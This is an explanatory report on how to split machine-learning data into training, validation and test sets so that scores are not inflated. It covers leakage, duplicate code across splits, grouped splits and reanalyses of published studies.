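# Designing training, validation and test splits that do not overstate performance on unseen data

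## What does a test score say about unseen data?

A prediction model is a program that takes in a description of a case and returns a label or a number. For example, it might predict whether a software function has a security flaw, or whether a brain recording comes from a person with schizophrenia. In machine learning, a learning procedure derives the model's rules from examples whose answers people already know. To estimate how well the model will do on cases that nobody has labelled yet, people usually keep some of the labelled examples away from the learning procedure, let the finished model predict them, and count how often it is right. The split is the division of the examples into a part for learning and a part for scoring. A badly designed split can give the model a higher score than it will reach in use.

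A record is one labelled example, such as a function, a commit (one saved change to a code base) or a recording. A group is a set of records that share an origin, such as all the functions in one project or all the recordings of one patient. The target population is the set of future cases that the test score should support a claim about.

Practitioners usually divide the records into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The developers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, such as a large one and a small one, or one that stops training now and one that trains for another hour. They use the test set once, to score the version they chose. A set's role depends on how it is used. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that a set someone watches to decide when to stop training is still development data, whatever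 its label.

The simplest way to fill the sets is a random split, which ignores groups and dates. When records are scarce, many researchers use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five or ten parts and, for each part, train a model on the other parts and score it on that one, so every record is held out once.

Several measures recur in this report. They apply to a classifier that sorts cases into positive (flawed or ill, for example) and negative. In a worked example by Baygin and colleagues, there are 100 cases of each kind, and the classifier flags 68 of the positives and wrongly flags 4 of the negatives.

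- Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, here 164 of 200, or 82%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are positive, here 68 of 72, or 94%. It falls when positives become rarer, even if the model stays the same.
- Recall is the share of positives that the model flags, here 68%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), here 0.79. It runs from 0 to 1.
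- AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score from the model than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC does not depend on where one sets the threshold for flagging.

### When the average is an estimate

Accuracy is the easiest of these to reason about, because it is a plain average over the held-out records. Write f for the model, x for the description of a case and y for its true label, and let the loss L be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The error rate on n held-out records is

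$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

while the quantity that people want to know is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[L(Y, f(X))],$$

the expected loss when cases come from P, the distribution of cases in the target population. The first number is a fair estimate of the second if the held-out records played no part in building f and if they resemble draws from P.

The difficulty lies in the second condition, which concerns how the held-out records relate to the training records as well as what they look like on their own. Suppose a model will be used on functions from projects absent from its training data. A test function from a project that also supplied training functions does not represent that use, even though the function itself never appeared in training.

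Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 functions, 100 from each of ten projects. For five of the projects, the collectors worked mostly from security fixes, so 90 of the 100 functions in each are vulnerable. In each of the other five, only 10 are. A model that learns nothing about vulnerabilities could still learn to identify each project by its naming habits and predict the project's most common label for every function. A random split into 800 training and 200 test functions puts about 80 functions from each project in the training set, so the model can identify every project in the test set. It gets about 180 of the 200 test functions right, an accuracy of about 90%.

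Then a company runs the model on an eleventh project. The model matches the new code to whichever known project has the most similar names, so it is equally likely to be right on 90% of the functions or on 10%, which averages to 50%. If the developers had held out two whole projects, one of each kind, and repeated this for different pairs, they would have found an average of about 50% before anyone relied on the model.

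Both figures are calculated correctly. If the company runs the model only on new functions in the original ten projects, and the way code is written in those projects doesn't change, then 90% is the right forecast and 50% is far too low. Whether a split is valid therefore depends on what the model will be used for.

### Imitating the intended use

Camacho (2025) argues in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* that the test set, the population of interest and the real-life use have to be consistent with each other. The further the validation departs from the use, the greater the risk of overestimating performance or, more rarely, underestimating it. This rule can loosen the requirements as well as tighten them. A model meant to improve practice in one hospital may need only two further cohorts of patients from that hospital, whereas a model for general use needs test samples from a different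 laboratory if the choice of laboratory affects the measurements.

Baygin and colleagues likewise advise deciding what will be new when the model goes into use (a record, a patient, a device or a hospital) before choosing the split. They also warn that a stable score can be falsely reassuring. Repeating a random split of patients' recordings many times will often give nearly the same score, because each repetition puts recordings from the same patients in both the training and test sets. The score still measures performance only on patients the model has already seen.

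Making the held-out data as different as possible from the training data is not the safest policy, and environmental mapping shows why. Researchers measure something, such as forest biomass, at a limited number of sites and train a model to predict it everywhere else. A random split tests the model on sites right next to its training sites, and nearby places tend to be alike. Spatial cross-validation keeps the two apart, for example by holding out whole blocks of territory. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites two global maps for which the two methods give very different scores. For the abundance of nematodes (small soil worms), the R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, was 0.46 with random cross-validation and 0.19 with spatial cross-validation. For a leaf trait, it was 0.62 with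 random and 0.30 with spatial.

The lower figure can be too pessimistic. Linnenbrink and colleagues tested this on a simulated map of biomass in part of the Amazon basin, where the true value was known at every point. They placed the training sites at random, unevenly, in clusters, or all outside the region to be mapped, then compared each validation method's estimate of the error with the actual error. They repeated this 100 times. Random cross-validation was too optimistic when the sites were clustered. Spatial blocks were too pessimistic when the sites were scattered evenly, because they made the model predict farther from the training sites than mapping the region required.

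The method Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend measures how far the places to be predicted lie from the nearest sampled site, then chooses the held-out parts so that the distances between held-out and training sites have about the same distribution. This gave reliable estimates for every arrangement of sites except the last, where the model had to predict a region it had no data from. The estimate there was too optimistic, and probably no reshuffling of the existing sites could have fixed it, since none of them resembled the new region closely enough. For such cases, they suggest claiming the estimated accuracy only for the part of the map whose conditions resemble the training data. For source code, origin can serve as a rough substitute for distance, with code from the same file nearest, then code from another file in the same project, then code from another project.

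### How information leaks

Leakage is any way a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) groups eight types of leakage into three families.

Their first family is the lack of a clean separation between training and test data. The crudest case is a study with no test set. More often, the separation fails before training, when researchers use all the records to fill in missing values or pick the most informative features (model inputs). Duplicates in the raw data also break the separation, as does adding copies of the rarer class before the split.

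The next type of leakage is the use of illegitimate features. One study predicted hypertension using, among other inputs, whether the patient took drugs for hypertension. A doctor who already knows the patient takes these drugs does not need the prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide this type further, because judging which inputs are legitimate requires knowledge of the subject.

In the remaining family of leakage, the test set does not match the claim. Test records may be older than training records although the model is supposed to predict the future. They may come from the same people as the training records. For example, a model presented as predicting gene mutations in new patients from tissue images was tested on patients from the training set. The sample may also be skewed, as in a study on detecting autism that left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to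 diagnose. As in the ten-project example above, Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test records as leakage unless the claim concerns cases with the same dependence.

Earlier writers did not count this last family, skewed test samples, as leakage, and a researcher can produce one while keeping training and test records strictly apart. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it has the same cause as other leakage (a correlation that is absent from the population of interest) and the same effect (an inflated score).

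The classification shows where an error enters but not how much damage it does. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tried to measure the damage on 2,047 tabular datasets by running each procedure with and without a given error. Rescaling the inputs with statistics from all the data, the textbook example of such an error, changed AUC by at most 0.005. Picking the best of several models by their test scores added about 0.04, and duplicates could add more than 0.07 at extreme settings. Random cross-validation does not reveal a mismatch between the split and how the model will be used, because shuffling destroys the order or grouping that would expose it. Roth leaves open whether these effect sizes carry over to text, images or grouped records, so they are a weak guide for source code.

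### How common it is

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected 22 reviews, from 17 fields, in which researchers had checked the machine-learning papers of their own field. Leakage turned up in every review and affected 294 papers in total. The project page for the work, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers when its table was last updated in May 2024. The affected papers include 11 of the 58 checked in a review of software engineering, 22 of 30 in computer security and 156 of 171 in law.

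These numbers are hard to turn into a rate for science as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound, because fields use different words for the same error and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. In a later post, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they guess that it is a vast underestimate. But reviewers may be more likely to examine a literature that already looks suspicious, which would raise the shares within each review.

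The problem has persisted since the table was last updated. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers on recognising schizophrenia from EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) and judged that about 65% had leakage in their evaluation. The median best accuracy was 97% in papers where they found leakage and 86% in papers where they found none. The two groups of papers used different methods, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

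### The civil war case

Counting affected papers does not show whether their conclusions were wrong, so Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed studies that predict civil wars from data such as a country's income and form of government. Several of these papers had reported that complex models like random forests, which combine many decision trees, far outperformed logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each input a single weight.

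A search found 124 papers. Fifteen of them predicted civil war and used a train-test split, and 12 of those shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in 4 of the 12, and these were the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. The 4 papers are by Muchlinski and colleagues; Colaresi and Mahmood; Wang; and Kaufman, Kraft and Sen. The supplement to Kapoor and Narayanan gives the scores before and after correction. If a study tested several complex models, the table shows the one with the best published score. If it had several logistic regressions, the last column gives the range.

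| Study | Measure | Complex model, published | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72–0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | accuracy | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

Wang's study is the only one in which a complex model keeps a lead worth mentioning, and that lead shrinks from 0.14 to 0.01. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained Wang's models on the years before 1988 and tested them on later years, logistic regression did better, scoring up to 0.80 against 0.77. The small drop for Kaufman, Kraft and Sen still matters because most countries stay at peace or at war from one year to the next. A rule that repeats last year's outcome has an accuracy of 0.975, and none of the corrected models beat it.

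Muchlinski and colleagues had a separate test set, but it still leaked. More than 95% of its values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values in it. They filled the gaps with a procedure that ran on training and test data together and could also use the label, war or peace, of each test record, so the filled-in values contained information about the label. For one variable, the share of agricultural exports in the economy, the filled-in values for peaceful cases fell in a narrow range. A random forest can learn such a range, while a logistic regression can only learn that war becomes more likely as a variable rises or falls. The leak therefore raised scores most for the flexible models, which decided the comparison that the paper was about.

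This effect is much larger than the 0.005 that Roth measured for rescaling, but the two findings are compatible because rescaling uses no labels and changes the values only a little. Here, a procedure with access to the labels had made up nearly all the values in the test set. Two later papers, one by Colaresi and Mahmood and one by Wang, reused training data that Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in, and so had the same problem. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen made a different mistake. Their inputs included variables from other datasets that recorded whether a civil war was going on.

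None of this was visible in the published text. Kapoor and Narayanan (2021) report in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, an early draft of the study, that they found all the errors by reading code and reran only one of the papers in which they had spotted nothing. Four out of 12 is therefore a minimum. The corrected scores have limits too, since Kapoor and Narayanan do not endorse a test set with 95% of its values missing, even when those values are filled in properly.

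Nine of the 12 papers also gave no significance test or margin of error when comparing models. One of the 12, by Blair and Sambanis, tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The model's AUC of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no significant difference between it and the models it was supposed to improve on.

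## What do copies on both sides of a split do to the score?

If the same function is in both the training set and the test set, a model can get it right from memory, which will not help with new code. Source code is especially prone to this leakage because programmers paste functions, copy files between projects and include whole libraries in their own code. Hernández López, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models*, cite a study of 4.5 million projects on GitHub, the main source of code datasets. The study found that 70% of the code consisted of clones of earlier files.

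Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, measured how duplicated code affects the scores of code models. Cross-set duplicates, which appear in both the training and test sets, usually raise the score. In-train duplicates, which are copies within the training set, give some files more weight during learning. In-test duplicates, which are copies within the test set, make the same answer count several times, so they raise the score if the model gets that file right and lower it otherwise.

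### The reported score as a weighted average

Suppose a set contains n files, of which m are distinct, and the distinct file $x_i$ occurs $c_i$ times. Allamanis defines the duplication factor d as the share of files that are surplus copies:

$$d = \frac{n - m}{n}$$

The ordinary average of a measure f, such as accuracy, then has two parts:

$$\hat{f} = (1-d)\,\bar{f} + d\,\beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} (c_i - 1)\,f(x_i)}{n - m}$$

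Here $\bar{f}$ is the unbiased score, which counts each distinct file once, and β, the duplication bias, is the average score on the surplus copies. If a test set has five files, with one file occurring three times and two others occurring once each, two of the five are surplus copies, so d is 2/5. If the model is right only on the repeated file, the unbiased accuracy is 1/3 and β is 1, so the reported accuracy is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6.

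The formula covers repeats inside one set, but copies across sets affect the score through the same kind of weighted average. Suppose a test set has 1,000 files, and 240 of them have copies in the training set. The model gets 90% of those 240 right and 50% of the other 760, for a total of 216 + 380 = 596 right answers. The developers report 59.6%, but someone who uses the model on new code will see 50%.

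The excess of 9.6 points is the share of copied files (0.24) times the gap between the two accuracies (40 points). A dataset can therefore contain many copies and still give nearly the right score if the model is about as accurate on the other files as on the copies.

### Finding copies that are not identical

The builders of all ten code datasets that Allamanis examined had already taken steps to remove exact copies. A common method is to compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint of its contents, and delete any file whose hash has come up before. This catches only identical files, since one extra space changes the hash. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, examined DiverseVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions whose builders had removed duplicates by hash without standardising the spacing first. With a random split, 3.3% of the vulnerable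 test functions still had a copy in training.

Removing duplicates by hash also fails when the hash is taken of something other than the model's input. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits datasets that turn malicious programs into images for a classifier to sort by family or type. The creators of one such dataset, MalNet-Tiny, had removed Android apps with matching file hashes. But two apps that differ only in their signing certificate have different file hashes and the same program code, so they produce the same image. In the published split, 14.9% of the test images were pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image.

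A near-duplicate is a record that differs from another only in small details, such as spacing, a few names or an added statement. To find them, Allamanis adapted SourcererCC, an existing clone finder. His detector reduces each file to its identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on) and its literals (fixed values such as numbers and strings). From these it builds a set, which holds each distinct name or value once, and a multiset, which also records how often each occurs. It then compares two files by Jaccard similarity, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

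$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The detector counts two files as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.8 for the sets of names and above 0.7 for the multisets, which also count repeats. Two files with 20 distinct names each, 18 of them shared, have a set similarity of 18/22, or 0.82, which is above the threshold. With 17 shared, it is 17/23, or 0.74, which is below it. The detector ignores files with fewer than 20 identifier tokens. If file A matches file B and B matches C, it puts all three in one cluster, even if A and C would not match on their own.

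Allamanis inspected 200 random pairs that the detector had flagged, from two datasets, and found no false matches. That check could not reveal copies the detector had missed. Because its fingerprints consist of names and values, the detector will treat a copied file as new if most of the names have been changed.

Detectors that compare sequences of tokens have a different weakness. They can miss a copy of a short function when only one token has changed. In *Beyond the Diff*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) link functions that share at least 80% of their five-token sequences. Changing one token in the middle of a function changes five sequences. If no sequence repeats, a 100-token function and its altered copy still share 91 of 101 distinct sequences, or 90%. A 30-token function and its altered copy share only 21 of 31, or 68%, so the 80% threshold misses the copy.

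A dataset may still contain near-duplicates when a detector finds none. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) describes a dataset of about 30,600 Java methods, with one split made after removing near-duplicates at a Jaccard threshold of 0.8. The paper reports that this split is currently equivalent to its random split, which suggests that the detector found nothing to remove. Yet the data include 4,964 patched versions of vulnerable methods, and in the C and C++ data of Ouchebara and Dupont, a fixed function differs from its vulnerable version by a median of two statements. A good detector would probably match many such pairs.

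The measured drop in accuracy also depends on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates. Larson and Leach compared 64-bit image fingerprints on the MaleVis dataset, using four limits, from 0 to 8, on how many bits could differ. Removing duplicates lowered accuracy by 3.7 points at the strictest limit and 7.3 points at the loosest.

### What copies did to the scores of code models

Across Allamanis's ten datasets, the duplication factor (d) ran from 4.7% to 68.7%. The highest was for Concode, a dataset of Java functions, and he notes that the others might also have higher factors if their records were single functions instead of whole files. In Java-Large, which has almost 1.9 million files, d was 20.2%. With 60% of the files in training and a random split, he expected 24.1% of the test files to have a copy on the other side. That share can exceed d because d leaves out one file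 from every cluster. Under a project split, which puts all files of a project into the same set, the share fell to 8.9%, because many copies, though far from all, are within the same project.

To measure the effect on scores, he trained models on data with the copies left in, then scored each one on two test sets, one that included cross-set copies and one with all duplicates removed. The trained model is the same in both cases, so any difference in score must come from the test files. He also retrained the models on data without duplicates. The first two rows of the table are for a simple neural network that predicts the next token of JavaScript code.

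| Task | Measure | Test with copies | Test without copies | Copies removed from training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, neural network | accuracy | 55.1% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| Next token, identifiers only | accuracy | 17.7% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Names of Java methods, code2vec | F1 | 0.510 | 0.447 | 0.460 |
| Names of JavaScript variables, JsNice | accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% | 29.4% |
| String values in JavaScript, PHOG | accuracy | 43.9% | 25.6% | 24.5% |

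Copies help most with the rare parts of code. Brackets and keywords are easy to predict anyway, but a variable name that occurs in only one project is nearly impossible to guess unless the same file is in the training set. This matters for code completion, where names are the hard part. The effect of copies also varies between tasks in ways that the copy rate does not predict. Java-Large and the JavaScript dataset have almost the same duplication factor, but code2vec lost 12% of its F1 on the first and JsNice lost 37% of its accuracy on the second.

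Removing duplicates from the training set as well had much less effect, except on JsNice. It did worse, perhaps because its default settings suited the larger dataset.

Larson and Leach checked more directly whether removing copies lowers the score only by shrinking the training set. They fixed a duplicate-free test set and removed everything that resembled it from the remaining data. They then compared training on distinct pictures with training on the same number of pictures including duplicates. The duplicates never gave a significant gain. Adding them to the distinct pictures made the training set 1.2 to 2.3 times as large but changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The drop in score therefore came from test pictures with a copy in training.

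Their figures also fit the weighted average. In MalNet-Tiny's published split, 36% of the test pictures had a copy or near-copy in training, and the model was 22 points more accurate on these than on the rest. Multiplying the two gives about 8 points, and removing duplicates from a random split of the same data lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. On Malimg, a third of the test pictures had a near-copy, but removing duplicates lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.1%, because the model classified nearly all the others correctly too. Across the seven datasets on which they retrained models, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five and did not fall measurably on the other two.

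### Which models gain most

Allamanis also varied the size of his neural network by widening the vectors that represent each token. The gap between the two test scores grew as the network did, and he attributes this to memorisation. If he is right, comparing models on data with copies can favour the one with the most capacity to memorise, even if it is no better on new code.

Later comparisons between different kinds of model suggest the opposite. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, ran the same detector with the same thresholds on SecretBench, a dataset of 97,479 code snippets for training tools that find passwords and keys left in code. Of these snippets, 69.3% were identical to at least one other, and a further 8.7% were near-duplicates. On a subset of 23,352 snippets, they compared models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which accounts for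 true and false positives and negatives and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

A random forest scored 0.89 on the full data, 0.77 when only one snippet from each identical group was kept, and 0.65 when tested only on snippets without copies. GraphCodeBERT, a neural network pretrained on millions of functions, scored 0.97, 0.92 and 0.90 under the same three conditions. Snippets without copies may also be harder in themselves, so leakage may not explain all of the last drop.

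The simplest method lost the most in the malware study too. This was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each picture the label of the most similar training picture, and it lost 17 to 34 points on the five affected datasets. Such a classifier is therefore a useful check for duplicates.

These results are consistent with Allamanis, who kept the model's design fixed and changed only its size. A pretrained network is larger than a random forest, but it has also learned more about code in general, so its score probably drops less when the copies are removed. Model size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much copies inflate a published score.

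### Copies in vulnerability datasets

Researchers usually build vulnerability detection datasets from commits that fix a security flaw. They label the functions each commit changed as vulnerable before the change and safe after it. Duplicates accumulate because different databases often point to the same fix and projects copy code from each other.

Ding and colleagues standardised the formatting of the functions in four datasets, then searched each training set only for exact copies of the vulnerable functions in the matching test set. They found copies of 18.9% of them in CVEfixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in CodeXGLUE. Croft and colleagues (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, ran Allamanis's detector on four datasets and counted about 10% of the entries as duplicates in Devign, the dataset behind CodeXGLUE.

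They also compared a model's MCC with and without the cross-set copies in the data:

- On Big-Vul it barely moved, from 0.830 to 0.829, although about 17% of the entries were duplicates.
- On Devign it fell from 0.284 to 0.244.
- On Juliet, a set of artificial test programs, it fell from 0.909 to 0.814.
- On D2A it fell from 0.774 to 0.141. The builders of D2A had entered the same function again for each line that a code-checking tool flagged, so a distinct function had 57 duplicates on average.

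For vulnerability detection, Croft and colleagues counted two functions as duplicates only if they had the same label. A fix often changes only a few lines, and a detector has to tell the vulnerable and fixed versions apart.

Ouchebara and Dupont collected 283,361 C and C++ functions, with vulnerabilities published up to October 2026, and removed exact copies, ignoring differences in spacing. When they split the functions at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in training. For 50%, the near-duplicate was the function's own fixed version, which has the opposite label. A model that copied the label of the most similar training function would get those cases wrong, so the 57% does not mean that over half the answers leaked. Keeping all functions from a commit in the same set reduced the 57% to 16%. They measured the overlap but not its effect on scores.

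When a vulnerability-repair model is tested on a function that was also in its training set, its training data already included the correct fix. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) retested VulRepair, which is given a vulnerable function and has to write the same fix as the developers. Its dataset merges BigVul and CVEfixes, which share many functions, and 796 of the 1,615 distinct test samples were also in the training set. The published accuracy was 44%, and Yadav and Wilson got an average of 40.4% over six training runs. Accuracy fell to 8.9% when they removed the shared samples from the training set, and to 13.2% when they removed them from the test set instead. The 40.4% and 13.2% figures imply that the original model repaired roughly two thirds of the copied functions.

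Removing the copies from training also changed the ranking of models. UniXcoder had a slight lead over VulRepair in the retest, at 41.0%, but came last of four models after the removal, at 4.8%.

Yadav and Wilson then found another 127 shared samples that an exact comparison had missed. Each input began with a tag for the category of weakness, and the same function sometimes carried different tags, so the copies matched only when they ignored the tags. Removing these samples as well lowered VulRepair's score to 7.1% or 10.3%, again depending on which side of the split they removed them from.

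Testing on a second dataset does not solve the problem by itself. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, compared seven vulnerability datasets, ignoring differences in spacing. In CVEfixes, 54% of the pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions repeated other pairs. Of the vulnerabilities in PrimeVul, which Ding and colleagues built to avoid such flaws, 69.8% also appeared in DiverseVul. A model trained on DiverseVul and tested on PrimeVul would therefore be tested on many functions from its training data.

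### Removing copies, weighting them, or keeping them

The two results for VulRepair show that it matters whether shared samples are removed from the training set or the test set. Removing them from the training set left 4,387 training samples and 1,615 test samples, while removing them from the test set left 5,183 and 819. The second option gives the model more to learn from, but chance affects the score more because the test set is smaller. Keeping all of each cluster of near-duplicates on one side of the split avoids this choice.

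Deleting copies can also change the mix of classes. Reducing each cluster in MaleVis to one image removed 58% of the data and raised the largest class's share of the test set from 12.9% to 29.4%. Such a shift may cause part of a drop in accuracy, so Larson and Leach also report measures that weight every class equally. Scores on those measures fell for the same five datasets.

Allamanis suggests an alternative that discards nothing, since small variations between near-duplicates may help a model learn. Each record gets the weight 1/c, where c is the number of records in its cluster, so the cluster as a whole counts once:

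$$\bar{f} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,f(z_j)$$

Here $z_j$ is the j-th of the n records, $w_j$ is its weight and m is again the number of distinct records.

In the earlier example with five files, each of the three copies gets a weight of 1/3, and the accuracy is again 1/3. The same weights can be used in the training loss. They don't solve the problem of copies on both sides of the split, because the model has still seen those test files in training, whatever their weight. Each cluster therefore has to be placed on one side of the split first.

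Whether copies belong in the test depends on how the tool is used. Allamanis argues that they should not count for code completion, because developers paste copied blocks instead of typing them token by token, so the tool rarely has to predict them. They do belong in a test of JsNice, which restores readable names in JavaScript after someone has shortened or scrambled them. Its authors told Allamanis that the code people submit often contains bundled libraries, in whatever version each developer uses. Recognising a known library is then part of its task, and a test without copies would understate how useful the tool is.

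Even when a model will meet copies in use, a random split may contain the wrong number of them. Larson and Leach split MOTIF, a malware dataset, by the month in which each program first appeared. Only 2.3% of the later programs had a near-duplicate among the earlier ones, compared with 17% to 18% in random splits. Someone sorting new malware would therefore meet some copies, but only about an eighth as many as a random split implies.

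## How are related records kept on the same side?

Removing copies still leaves records that resemble each other because they share an origin, like the functions of one project in the ten-project example. A grouped split puts every record of a group into the same set. A group can be a project, a commit, an author, a patient or a cluster of near-duplicates.

A random split almost never keeps a group together by luck. Suppose each record goes to training with probability p, independently of the others, and each group has m records. A test record then has m − 1 group-mates. All of them miss the training set with probability (1 − p)^(m − 1), so the chance that at least one is in training is

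$$1-(1-p)^{m-1}$$

If records are split at random with 80% in training, a test record from a group of five has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having at least one related record in training. The chance is 96% for groups of three and 80% for pairs. Putting only half the records in training barely helps, since the chance for groups of five is still 94%. When each project supplies dozens of functions, a random split in effect tests the model on projects it saw in training.

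The formula gives only the share of test records with a relative in training. As with copies, the effect on the score also depends on how much more accurate the model is on those records.

### Choosing the group and assigning it whole

The intended use determines how records should be grouped. If a tool will check new commits in projects it has learned from, grouping by commit may be enough. If its makers will sell it to other companies, the records have to be grouped by project.

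A group can also be too broad for the task. Avram and Ţurcaş (2026), in *CHiPS*, built a classifier that picks which of ten Romanian authors wrote a text. Grouping by author would have filled the test set with authors the model had never seen and so could not name. They grouped by work instead, taking the author and title from each file name, ignoring any part number, and keeping all files with the same author and title in one set. The 400 files formed 392 groups, with 276 for training, 58 for validation and 58 for testing. If a test work had several files, they averaged the model's outputs so that the work counted once.

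Such a key is only as reliable as the names it is built from. Avram and Ţurcaş audited a larger public collection of Romanian stories and found files with matching authors and titles but substantially different texts, so a sample of the groups is worth checking by hand.

Assigning groups to folds (the parts used in cross-validation) is easy when the groups are all the same size. The worked example for *bioLeak*, an R package for building such splits, has 40 simulated people with three records each (Korkmaz, 2026). Each of its five folds holds eight people, so every round tests on 24 records and trains on 96. In real projects, groups differ in size and in their share of positive cases, so the assignment has to balance both across folds.

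A common solution is a greedy algorithm, which places one group at a time and never moves it afterwards. In this invented example, the algorithm divides eight projects into four folds. The projects contain 1,000 functions, 200 of them vulnerable. The last column shows each project's fold.

| Project | Functions | Vulnerable | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 45 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 60 | 2 |
| C | 150 | 15 | 3 |
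| D | 100 | 30 | 4 |
| E | 90 | 10 | 4 |
| F | 70 | 15 | 3 |
| G | 50 | 5 | 4 |
| H | 40 | 20 | 3 |

The algorithm starts with the largest project. Let a be the project's share of all vulnerable functions and b its share of all safe ones. Let P and N be the shares of vulnerable and safe functions that a fold already holds. The project goes to the fold with the smallest value of

$$aP + bN$$

This choice keeps the sum of the squared shares as small as possible at each step, which pushes the folds toward equal shares. Projects A to D each go into an empty fold, where the value is 0.

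The last step, placing H, shows why labels matter. The folds already hold 300, 200, 220 and 240 functions. A rule based only on size would put H in fold 2, leaving that fold with 80 vulnerable functions out of 240. H has 10% of all vulnerable functions and 2.5% of the safe ones, so the value is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.025 × 0.175 = 0.034 for fold 2 and 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.025 × 0.2375 = 0.021 for fold 3. Fold 3 has the lowest value of the four, so H goes there.

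The finished folds have 300, 200, 260 and 240 functions, of which 15%, 30%, 19% and 19% are vulnerable, compared with 20% overall. Folds 1 and 2 cannot be balanced while projects stay whole, because A alone has more than a quarter of the functions and B has more than a quarter of the vulnerable ones. Baygin and colleagues also warn that perfect balance may be impossible when groups have to stay whole. Using three folds would make each one large enough for either project, but would leave less training data each time.

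StratifiedGroupKFold, in the Python library scikit-learn, follows the same principle. It assigns the groups with the most uneven label counts first and measures balance by the standard deviation of each label's share across folds. For a single split, one fold can serve as the test set, another as the validation set, and the rest as the training set.

### When groups overlap

A commit belongs to one project, so splitting by project keeps each commit's records together. It can still separate an author's records, because one person may write code in several projects. If no author or project may appear on both sides, the usual method is to link any two records that share either one. The split then assigns each connected component, a set of records that can be reached from each other by following links, to one side.

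Components can grow quickly. If one developer wrote code in projects A and C, and another in C and F, the three projects become one component of 520 functions, even though nobody worked on both A and F. That component holds more than half the data, so four folds of similar size are no longer possible.

Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured this effect in six collections of instructions and similar texts. They linked passages by nearly identical wording, by membership of the same document, and then by both. The table gives the share of the data in the largest component for three of the collections.

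| Collection | Linked by wording | Linked by document | Linked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.17% | 0.06% | 41.6% |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

In Doc2Dial, using either kind of link alone leaves hundreds of components to distribute, but using both leaves 18, and one of those contains nearly everything. A single repeated sentence can join two whole documents. WIQA has only 63 links by wording, so combining the two kinds changes little. In three other collections, the largest component grew to between 10% and 14% of the collection. Zheng and Xu chose MyFixit because they already knew that it collapsed, so the two collapses among these six collections are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

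The number of components can hide the problem. MyFixit still has 5,375 of them after the collapse. Zheng and Xu therefore also compute an effective number,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the data in component j. Ten components of equal size give 10. MyFixit gives 5.8 and Doc2Dial 1.02.

How to handle a giant component depends on the use. If the tool will be applied to new projects by developers already in the training data, the links by author are unnecessary. Putting the giant component into training is simple, but the test set then contains only the records outside it, which make up 1.2% of the data in Doc2Dial and may be unusual. One can also split the component where it is most weakly connected and delete the records that still link the two sides. Zheng and Xu cite earlier work by Guvenilir and Doğan, on drugs and their protein targets, that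 used both deletion and this kind of division.

Another option is to split each kind of group separately and discard records whose groups land on different sides. If 80% of authors and 80% of projects go to training, independently of each other, about 64% of records have both their author and their project in training, and about 4% have both in the test set. Discarding the remaining 32% loses a lot of data, but the model is then tested on records whose author and project are both new.

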